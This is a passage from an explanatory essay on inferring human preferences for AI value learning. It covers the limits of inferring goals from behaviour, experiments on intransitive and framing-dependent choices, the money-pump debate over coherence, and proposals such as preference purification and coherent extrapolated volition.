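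Neurons are not labelled as beliefs, preferences or biases. In a discussion with Armstrong, Byrnes guessed that even with a perfect model of the brain, he would still need a rule for translating it into those terms. Suppose that a researcher finds one circuit in the cake eater that responds to sweetness and another that is active when she thinks about her health, and that the sweetness circuit usually wins. This would be good evidence against a simple reflex, but it would not show whether the sweetness circuit carries one of her goals or interferes with them. The researcher could decide that her goals are whatever her deliberate planning aims at, or whatever most strongly drives her choices, as studies of the brain's value signals tend to assume. Either rule is a normative assumption about which part of the mechanism counts as her goals.

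Some philosophers would take the rule from evolutionary history. According to teleosemantics, biological function determines what thoughts and desires are about. Ruth Millikan, who developed the view in the 1980s, identifies a trait's function with the effects that led selection to preserve it. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, and a diseased heart has the same function even though it pumps badly. Likewise, a desire's function is to help bring about some outcome, and that outcome is what the desire is for, even if the person never achieves it. David Papineau defends a similar account, in which selection can also happen through learning within a lifetime.

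This view gives a clear reason to reject the anti-rational explanation of the cake. If evolution or learning preserved a state because it led its owner to sweet food, then the state is a desire for sweet food, even if a researcher's model calls it hatred. The view also allows for mistakes, since a desire can fail to do what it is supposed to do.

However, most traits have several effects that helped to preserve them. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with the frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things that in the wild are mostly insects. Millikan thinks the frog's brain state represents food, because catching food helped its ancestors. Karen Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system evolved to detect such things. A taste for cake is ambiguous in the same way. It could be a desire for sweetness, for energy or even for children,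 and an artificially sweetened cake would satisfy only the first.

New desires, such as wanting to finish a doctorate, are a further difficulty because they did not help anyone's ancestors reproduce. Millikan answers that a new desire gets its function from the older mechanism that produced it. This may be right, but a researcher would then need to know what that mechanism was supposed to produce in this particular case. Teleosemantics therefore assumes that people want the outcomes that explain why selection or learning preserved their desires, and it also assumes some rule for choosing among those outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a related proposal, to treat apparent biases as rational responses to ancestral environments, because it assumes that people aim at roughly what evolution selects for.

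Most people who see a friend refuse dessert, look at it longingly and then take a bite have a fairly good idea of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorems apply to human observers too, so people must share some normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. In an example from a reader of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a machine could infer that a coffee drinker would rather not depend on coffee and drinks it by mistake. It could also infer that people who have never tried heroin want it, because they would seek it out after trying it, and that they abstain by mistake. The two inferences have the same form, but almost everyone would reject the one about heroin.

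A machine could copy this human habit of reading other minds, and Armstrong's later method for combining preferences builds on judgements of this kind. The machine would then assume that a mistake is whatever people would generally call one. That works well for heroin, but two observers from different families could easily disagree about whether eating cake every afternoon is a weakness or a pleasure. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments from 1974 in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

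### Learning biases along with rewards

Researchers have tried to build some of these assumptions into learning systems. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that jointly infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and tendency to give in to temptation. In one example, a woman takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The same shop had a closer branch, which suggests that she hadn't set out to buy a doughnut.

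The program allows for the possibility that she discounts later rewards too steeply. In a simplified version, a reward *d* steps away is worth 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 and is three steps away, and the café is worth 10 and is five steps away.

| Where she is | Doughnut | Café | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/6 = 1.67 | Café |
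| At the doughnut shop | 6/1 = 6 | 10/3 = 3.33 | Doughnut |

Her walk also limits how much the café could be worth to her relative to the doughnut. She would have set off towards the café only if it was worth more than 1.5 times as much as the doughnut, and she would have walked past the shop if the café was worth more than three times as much. So her giving in to the doughnut is evidence that she values the café more.

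Evans and colleagues then showed the program three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts on two of them and on the third took a long detour around the doughnut shop to reach the café. The program put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59%. Of 50 human judges who saw the same trips, 54% concluded that the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is consistent with the program's answer but also with an even split. In another experiment, 120 judges who knew from earlier trips that the person liked the café rated explanations about temptation highest.

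The program succeeds because its designers specified which mistakes people can make. They also decided to count the undiscounted value as what the woman wants, rather than the value she feels at the shop door. Someone who thought people should live in the moment could use the same equations and conclude that she wanted the doughnut. Evans and colleagues judged their program by its agreement with human observers, so the test could not show that either the program or the observers had the right normative assumption. They list finding an alternative standard as a priority for future work.

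A person's bias can make their preferences easier to infer, if the researcher knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so her behaviour doesn't show which reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

Perhaps a machine could learn the biases from data instead of having its designers list them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people who moved around a grid containing seven good or bad squares. Some were rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also acted with some randomness. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how these people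 planned. They judged the inferred rewards by computing the best way to pursue them and measuring how much of the highest possible true reward this would obtain. They also tested how well each method predicted people's moves after the grid's walls changed.

| What the learner relied on | True reward obtained, average over all simulated people | Correct predictions for a fully rational person |
|---|---|---|
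| People are fully rational | 67% | 61% |
| People are noisily rational | 80% | 60% |
| The true rewards in some other tasks | 90% | 62% |
| People are close to rational, with biases learned from data | 86% | 64% |
| No assumption about rationality | 3% | 72% |

The learner with no assumption about rationality made the best predictions but was almost useless for helping. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives reason to expect this, since a learner can predict behaviour perfectly with the wrong planner and the wrong reward. Learning the biases did better than assuming a standard kind of rationality, but Shah and colleagues were not optimistic about the method. When the simulated person was fully rational, an exact planner obtained 98% of the true reward, compared with 87% for the network that had seen known rewards. The network lost more reward through inaccuracy than it gained through flexibility.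 Each simulated person also had the same bias in every task, whereas real people's biases may vary between tasks.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also starts from cases where the rewards are known and learns how behaviour depends on them. Engineers can set these rewards for a robot in a laboratory, but with a human being, somebody has to say what she really wanted in the training examples, and that judgement introduces the normative assumption.

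Another response is to accept the uncertainty. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider every reward function that fits the evidence and choose the option with the best worst-case result across them. For the cake eater, this would mean tossing a coin unless someone had first ruled out that she hates cake. The method helps with the doubts that remain after a researcher has made some assumptions, but it can't replace those assumptions.

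Experiments can reveal more than passive observation if the researcher knows roughly what sort of bias to look for. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that under one kind of fixed bias, an observer cannot tell biased users of an AI system from unbiased ones by their actions, even across different environments. If the bias depends on what users already believe, as confirmation bias does, a series of interventions that offer no reward can expose it. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how the person would respond to every intervention. The interventions help here because the researcher assumes a particular model of how bias works.

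### Should people show a machine what they want or tell it?

People can also describe their preferences in words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared this approach with inferring preferences from choices, in an experiment with 267 American adults. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, based on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, received a participant's choices, and another received the instructions. Both then predicted what the participant would choose from 13 new pairs.

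The agent that saw a participant's choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the one that read the participant's written instructions and 65% for one that knew nothing about the participant. Two choices were as useful as the written instructions, provided the researchers did not pick the easiest ones. The participants seem to have had difficulty putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions for them based on their choices, accuracy rose to 73%.

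Results varied widely between people. Choices were the better guide for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. When the agents were not equally accurate, only 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance.

The result is useful for designing AI agents, but the comparison favours choices over instructions, because Ellis and Huang measured success by how well the agent predicted further choices. If a participant regretted a habit and instructed the agent to avoid it, the agent would have lost points for obeying. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because of a bias towards the present, it may be unclear which are true.

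An agent that receives both kinds of evidence has to favour one when they conflict. Ellis and Huang found that Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. They suggest differences in training explain the gap. If so, the two companies have given their models different normative assumptions, perhaps without intending to.

Some participants were hard to predict by either method. Ellis and Huang counted how often each person reversed a preference in a way that violates the standard economic theory of risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Each additional reversal reduced the accuracy of the agent with the choices by 2.6 percentage points and that of the agent with the instructions by 4.1 points. Three-quarters of the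 participants made at least one reversal.

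## Are human preferences coherent enough to form a utility function?

The reversals in Ellis and Huang's experiment matter for value learning because a program can recover a person's utility function from her choices only if she has one. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved which conditions her preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them.

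### The von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions

The conditions concern lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each of several outcomes, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, she likes the first at least as much as the second, or the second at least as much as the first | She cannot rank a job abroad against staying near her parents, but does not regard them as equally good |
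| Transitivity | If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z | She prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea |
| Independence | If she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead | She prefers tea to coffee, but prefers a coin toss between coffee and water to one between tea and water |
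| Continuity | If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | She prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to death, but no chance of death is small enough for her to accept it for the extra dollar |

If her preferences meet all four conditions, there is a function *u* such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

expected utility = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

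Here the lottery yields outcome *x*₁ with probability *p*₁, and so on. If her preferences violate any of the conditions, no such function exists.

The utility function contains more information than a ranking. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 rank tea, coffee and water in the same order as 30, 5 and 0, but the two sets imply different choices between lotteries. With the first set, a woman would be indifferent between a certain coffee and a coin toss between tea and water. With the second, she would give up the coffee for any lottery between tea and water in which the chance of tea is better than one in six. If she is in fact indifferent when the chance of tea is 70%, her utilities can be written as 1, 0.7 and 0. Multiplying these by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the preferences they represent, so 32, 23 and 2 would do equally well. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same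 way, in their zero point and the size of their degrees. Because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, the numbers can't be used to determine whether she wants tea more than her neighbour does.

### A money pump

Some philosophers defend these conditions by describing people who lose money because they violate them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a man offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The same university could instead make him an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate one to the assistant one, because an extra $500 does not make up for the lost prestige. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays $1,000 more.

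The dean charges the man $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant professorship, another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and another $20 to swap that for the full professorship. The man now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps. No utility function fits the man's preferences, because the utility of the full professorship would have to be higher than itself.

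If he knew the dean's plan, he could protect himself. He would foresee paying for the third swap, so he would see that accepting the second would leave him with the full professorship and less money. He prefers the assistant professorship to that, so he would stop after the first swap. Gustafsson accepts this objection and changes the scheme. In the dean's case, the dean would first offer to end the meeting for $20 and leave the man his full professorship. If he refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. If he refuses everything, he keeps the full professorship and his money.

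The man reasons backwards from the last offer. He would accept the assistant post, since he prefers it to the full professorship. Refusing the associate post would therefore mean getting the assistant one, so he would accept the associate post. Refusing to pay would then mean getting the associate post, and he would rather have the full professorship, even if it costs him $20. So he pays to keep a post he could have kept for free, although he knew the whole scheme in advance. Gustafsson takes the loss as a sign that the preferences are irrational. He does not claim that such deans are common or that cyclic preferences usually do harm.

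### Contradiction, instability and incompleteness

Someone can lack a single utility function because her preferences are contradictory, unstable or incomplete. Preferences are contradictory if no function fits them even at one time. They are unstable if a function fits them at each moment, but that function changes from moment to moment. They are incomplete if she has no ranking of some options.

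Contradictory, unstable and incomplete preferences can look alike to a program whose only data is a person's choices. If she takes the apple on some days and the orange on others, the usual model of noisy rationality treats the variation as random error. More data would help only if the variation really is error. If her preferences are contradictory, more data will make the contradiction clearer. If they are unstable, the program will be averaging several utility functions, and if they are incomplete, it will be fitting numbers to arbitrary choices.

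### Do people's preferences run in circles?

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles to look for preferences like those of Gustafsson's professor. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the likelier win when they compared the first gamble with the last, because that difference was too large to ignore.

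*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) describes how Tversky tested whether people have intransitive preferences. He screened 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of them. These eight then chose between the options in each of ten pairs 20 times, over five weekly sessions. Tversky concluded that five of them had intransitive preferences. Later researchers found a flaw in his statistical test, reanalysed the data and put the number between one and three.

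The test is difficult because people do not always choose the same way, so Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble she chose more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show how this can mislead. A student offers his adviser two meeting places at a time. Two-thirds of the time she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. This looks like a cycle, but she simply picks whichever place is closer to where she has just taught:

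| Day | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library, coffee shop, alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop, alumni centre, library |

Each ranking is transitive, so her preferences are unstable but not contradictory. Regenwetter and colleagues derive a test that separates the two. If all the variation comes from switching between transitive rankings, then for any three options

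P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which passes. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time would score 1.1 and fail, even though clear majorities of their choices rank A first, B second and C third. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's results and those of more than 20 other studies, and found that many data sets collected to show intransitivity were consistent with transitive preferences.

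Ranyard and colleagues disagree. They reanalysed Tversky's experiment and six replications, using a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, and found that many participants' majority choices did form cycles, as the model predicted. The dispute is partly about definitions, since the adviser's majority choices also form a cycle. Whoever is right, the adviser has no single utility function over meeting places. She does have a stable function over walking distances, but a researcher would find it only by learning where she teaches.

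Cycles become more common when researchers design gambles to produce them. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries around a mathematical curiosity, the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. Here is a simple case of the same kind, with three equally likely prizes in each lottery:

| Lottery | Possible prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $9 | $5 |
| B | $1, $6, $8 | $5 |
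| C | $3, $5, $7 | $5 |

If each lottery is drawn independently, A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Anyone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna found that such cycles could be the most common pattern over their lotteries, even after they allowed for transitive preferences combined with random variation. Their findings show that these cycles exist, but not how often they would occur in everyday choices.

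### Allais's gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais challenged a different condition, independence, in 1953. In dollars, his best-known example is a draw of one ticket from 100:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

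Many people choose A over B and D over C. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. If we ignore them, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Choosing A over B therefore implies

0.11 *u*($1 million) > 0.10 *u*($5 million) + 0.01 *u*(nothing)

and choosing D over C implies the opposite. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, whatever the person's attitude to money or risk.

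In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with much smaller prizes. In the first choice, 82% of participants took the certain prize, and in the second, 83% took the slightly less likely but larger one. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the choice problems from the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced the original result for 94% of the items, though the effects were often weaker. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reports that every result replicated in Australia and Hong Kong, but only 77% did in Bulgaria and Chile, which had the smallest samples. It also reports Ruggeri's caution that the findings are tendencies, not universal rules.

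Someone who makes Allais's choices may still have a complete and transitive ranking of all gambles. Her choices rule out an expected-utility function but not every function, and Kahneman and Tversky proposed one that gives extra weight to outcomes that are certain. A machine could in principle maximise that function on her behalf, but someone would first have to decide whether the extra weight reflects what she wants or a mistake about probability.

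### When the question changes the answer

Other experiments are harder to reconcile with any fixed ranking. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. They paired safe bets with risky ones of almost equal average value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Students chose a bet from each pair, and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

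Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where gamblers played with their own money, and found the same pattern. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later tried to discredit the finding with a study that used real payments and controlled for several possible explanations, but they found it again. The likely cause is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. A machine that inferred these gamblers' preferences from their choices between bets would therefore rank the bets in the opposite order from one that used the prices they set.

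Wording can have a similar effect. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these, 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first, although the outcomes were the same. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and confirmed the effect, but found it to be about half as large.

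These people had feelings about saving lives, and each group's answers make sense on their own. But a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and their ranking depended on how the outcomes were described. Rayo and Becker's model of happiness raises a related problem, because in it the value of an income depends on what the person earned last year. A utility function could account for this by taking last year's income as an input. It could also take the wording of the question as an input, but few people would want a machine to let the number of deaths depend on wording.

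In the photograph experiments that Hibbard describes, people may have had only a weak preference. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, who call the effect choice blindness, reported in 2005 that 120 participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. The researchers later secretly swapped samples of jam and tea in a supermarket, and shoppers often explained why they preferred the jam they had just rejected. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half of the swaps. In a follow-up with faces, participants who had missed a switch became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. This suggests that a false report of what people chose can create a preference, which is a danger for any system that tells users what they like. However, few people have settled views about strangers' faces, and the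 results do not show that choice blindness extends to major choices such as a spouse or career.

### How nearly choices fit a single function

Most of these experiments use problems that researchers designed to produce inconsistency. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) measured how consistent people are on problems that were not designed for that purpose. In an online experiment, 1,182 Dutch adults each solved 25 budget problems. In each problem, they divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out one account at random. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one problem to the next.

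Suppose that in one problem a participant can put up to 100 points in the blue account, up to 50 in the red one, or a mix in which each red point replaces two blue ones. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another problem the rate is reversed, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. In the first problem, her second choice would have used only 40 + 40 = 80 of the 100 points available. Her first choice would also have used only 80 in the second problem, so each time she could have had the combination she chose the other time with a fifth of her budget left over. No utility function in which more points are better fits both choices.

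The consistency score measures how far a researcher would have to shrink the budgets to remove all such contradictions. Here they would have to shrink by 20%, so she scores 0.80. If she never contradicted herself, she would score 1, and some utility function would fit all her choices, by a theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory experiment, even though they faced 50 problems and had more opportunities to contradict themselves.

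An average of 0.881 is evidence of considerable consistency, but even random choices would score well above zero. A high score also doesn't imply good choices. Someone who put every point in the blue account, however expensive blue points were, would score 1. Because both accounts were equally likely to pay, Choi and colleagues tested for this by adding a mirror image of each participant's choices with the accounts swapped. The average then fell to 0.733.

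Older participants scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger ones, and those with low incomes about 3 points lower than those with high incomes. Choi and colleagues (2014) also report that a household whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more wealth, after controlling for income, education and other factors. They interpret the score as a measure of decision-making ability. However, Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found that consistency scores had low reliability across eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants, so a person's score on one occasion is a poor predictor of their score on another. Such scores may still be useful for comparing large groups, but they are a poor measure of how coherent a particular person is.

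The budget problems also test less than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. A participant with a perfect score has behaved as if she had a complete and transitive ranking, but she could still make Allais's choices. And because the choices involve only points, the experiment cannot show whether people are as consistent when they weigh a friendship against a promotion.

### Options that nobody has ranked

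Nearly all these experiments make people choose, so they cannot easily show that someone has no preference. Someone who shrugs and picks the apple looks as if she prefers it, and if she picks it half the time, she looks indifferent. But indifference is different from having no ranking, and the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang developed an argument that shows how to tell them apart.

In Thornley's version of the small-improvement argument, a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. She still does not prefer the egg when a dollar is added to it. If the egg and the album were equally good to her, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg, just as she would prefer $11 to $10. So they are not equally good to her, and her preferences do not rank them.

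One reply is that she does have a ranking and just hasn't worked it out. This is sometimes true, and an extra dollar would then be too little to settle her doubts. The reply fits Gustafsson's definition of a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator can add numbers whose sum it has never stored. By that definition, a woman who has never thought about the egg may have complete preferences. But if she thinks about both options for a month, knows all the facts and still does not find that a dollar matters, it is harder to believe she has a hidden ranking. Chang thinks such options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, and she calls them "on a par".

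The difference matters in practice. Suppose a machine watches this woman choose between eggs and albums many times, and she picks each half the time. Using the noisy-rationality model, it would infer that they have the same utility. It would then swap her album for an egg and a dollar, and count this as a small improvement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the assumption of complete preferences among the limitations of reward and utility functions as models of what people want.

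### Does a rational agent have to be coherent?

Even if people are incoherent, coherence might be a standard they ought to meet, or one that any sufficiently capable agent would meet. One difficulty for both views is that a person can remove a contradiction by describing her options in more detail. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning down mountaineering would be cowardly. The cycle disappears if staying at home and staying at home as a coward count as different outcomes.

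If every difference between options counted, however, no choices could ever contradict one another. The professor could insist that a post he has bought back is not the post he had before. Gustafsson therefore allows only distinctions that a person may rationally care about, such as cowardice. This rule is plausible, but applying it requires judging which concerns are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind cannot be inferred from behaviour.

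The main dispute is about completeness. Suppose the woman holds the egg and a dollar. Someone offers her the album for them, and then offers her the egg alone for the album. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and lose a dollar for nothing. But nothing compels her to, and Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone. He therefore builds a stronger scheme. Imagine that she holds the egg and $2, that even $2 would not make her prefer the egg to the album, and that she knows she will get these offers in order, until she accepts one:

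| Offer | What she ends up with if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The egg and $1 |
| 2 | The egg alone |
| 3 | The album and $1 |
| 4 | The album alone |
| Refuses all four | The egg and $2 |

She works backwards again. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, since she does not rank the album against the egg and $2. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with only the album, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album and $1, so she would accept it. At the second offer she might take either the egg alone or the album and $1, since she does not rank them. Refusing the first offer could leave her with only the egg, and could not get her anything she prefers to what is on offer. So she accepts the first offer and ends up with the egg and $1, when she could have refused everything and kept $2.

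Thornley replies that she can avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she refuses the egg and $1, she will not later accept the egg alone, and the same goes for the album. Knowing this, she can safely refuse the first offer. She will finish with either the egg and $2 or the album and $1, and she considers neither worse than anything she refused. Thornley also proves that the policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices.

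Gustafsson's argument assumes that only the options still open to the woman should affect what she chooses, so what she turned down earlier is a sunk cost, like the price of a ticket for a play she no longer wants to see. The comparison is not convincing, because someone who sits through a bad play to use her ticket gives up a better evening. The woman gives up nothing she prefers, since the policy only settles choices that her preferences leave open. Gustafsson would answer that if both options are permissible at the time, her history cannot make one of them irrational. But Thornley does not need either option to be irrational, because a permissible habit of following the policy is enough to protect her.

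The dispute has attracted attention in AI safety because of an older argument that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility. According to this argument, theorems show that any agent without a utility function will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse for it in some respect and better in none, and advanced AI systems would avoid such strategies. Thornley denies that these theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. The Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which links undominated policies to expected utility, assumes complete and transitive preferences. The argument therefore has to rely on money pumps, whose conclusions depend on assumptions that an AI system might not satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also conclude that rational agents need not maximise expected utility,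 citing Thornley, Adam Bales and Sami Petersen.

Thornley's argument about sure losses is stronger, because his policy shows that an agent can leave options unranked without being open to exploitation. This also weakens the case for transitivity, independence and continuity, because Gustafsson's arguments for them all assume completeness. He also says that his argument for continuity is only almost a money-pump argument. But Gustafsson's argument against cycles of strict preference, such as the professor's, does not depend on completeness. The professor strictly prefers each contract to the one before it, and Thornley's guarantee would not cover him because it assumes that strict preferences are transitive.

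So the professor probably has good reason to change his preferences, but the money pump does not show which one he should drop. If he stops preferring the assistant professorship to the full one, the full professorship comes first. If he stops preferring the full to the associate, the associate professorship comes first. If he stops preferring the associate to the assistant, the assistant professorship comes first. All three rankings are coherent, and he would take a different job under each.

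## What can be built from partly coherent preferences?

Anyone helping the professor whose preferences ran in a circle would have to pick one of the three coherent rankings for him. Most people's preferences are partly coherent, meaning they are consistent for some choices and contradictory, unstable or missing for others. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed four ways of working with such preferences: correcting mistakes in them, predicting what people would prefer on reflection, weighting them and combining them into one function, and leaving some options unranked.

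### Correcting mistakes

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. This is difficult when people's choices depend on how the options are presented. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which students valued coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and decided whether to sell it for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among those choosing and $7.12 among those selling.

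In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a welfare criterion for such cases. By their criterion, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. Suppose a woman's valuations match the two medians. She would take the mug over $3 and $8 over the mug in both versions of the experiment, so the criterion ranks $8 above the mug and the mug above $3. She would take $5 over the mug when choosing but would not sell the mug for $5, so the criterion does not rank the mug against $5.

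Economists can fill some of these gaps by discarding choices that people made by mistake. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. The visitors don't want to be run over, so stepping out is clearly a mistake. But it isn't clear which choices about the mug to discard. If an economist ignores the selling prices, the mug is worth $3.12 to the woman, and if he ignores the other choices, it is worth $7.12. The usual explanation for the difference is that people feel losses more strongly than gains, but this doesn't show which valuation is mistaken.

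Some economists go further and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

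Purification works best when there is an obvious standard of success. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell identical energy under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that economists can reasonably call this a mistake, because people would rather pay less for the same thing.

There is no such standard for choosing snacks. In a 1998 field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch. It seems irrational to let today's hunger affect next week's snack, but more attention and better information would not necessarily show a worker whether to prefer an apple or a Mars bar.

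Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent already knows which snack it wants, but the shell interferes with its choice. Economists study the psychology of the shell but never explain how the inner agent thinks or where its preferences come from.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist could look for a coherent set of preferences without supposing that anything inside the person already holds them. This answers the charge about the inner agent, but the professor's case shows that coherence is not enough to identify a person's true preferences, because all three ways of repairing his ranking are equally coherent. The dispute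 is also narrower than it first appears, since Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Econ within* (2016), their reply to Hausman, that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

### Predicting what people would want on reflection

Purification usually keeps a person's goals fixed and corrects her reasoning. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious method called coherent extrapolated volition. A machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on these wishes where they converged and where different people's wishes agreed.

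The proposal is most convincing when someone has made a factual mistake. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help him would give him box B. The helper does not need a theory of which desires are rational, because the man would ask for box B himself if he knew where the diamond was.

Changes in values are harder to predict, because the result may depend on what a person hears first. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong gives the example of a woman who has never thought much about liposuction. She comes to oppose it if the machine introduces it as a way for lazy people to cheat, but to approve of it if the machine introduces it as a way for efficient people to optimise. Both descriptions are of the same operation, so more facts about it may not settle which view she should have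 reached.

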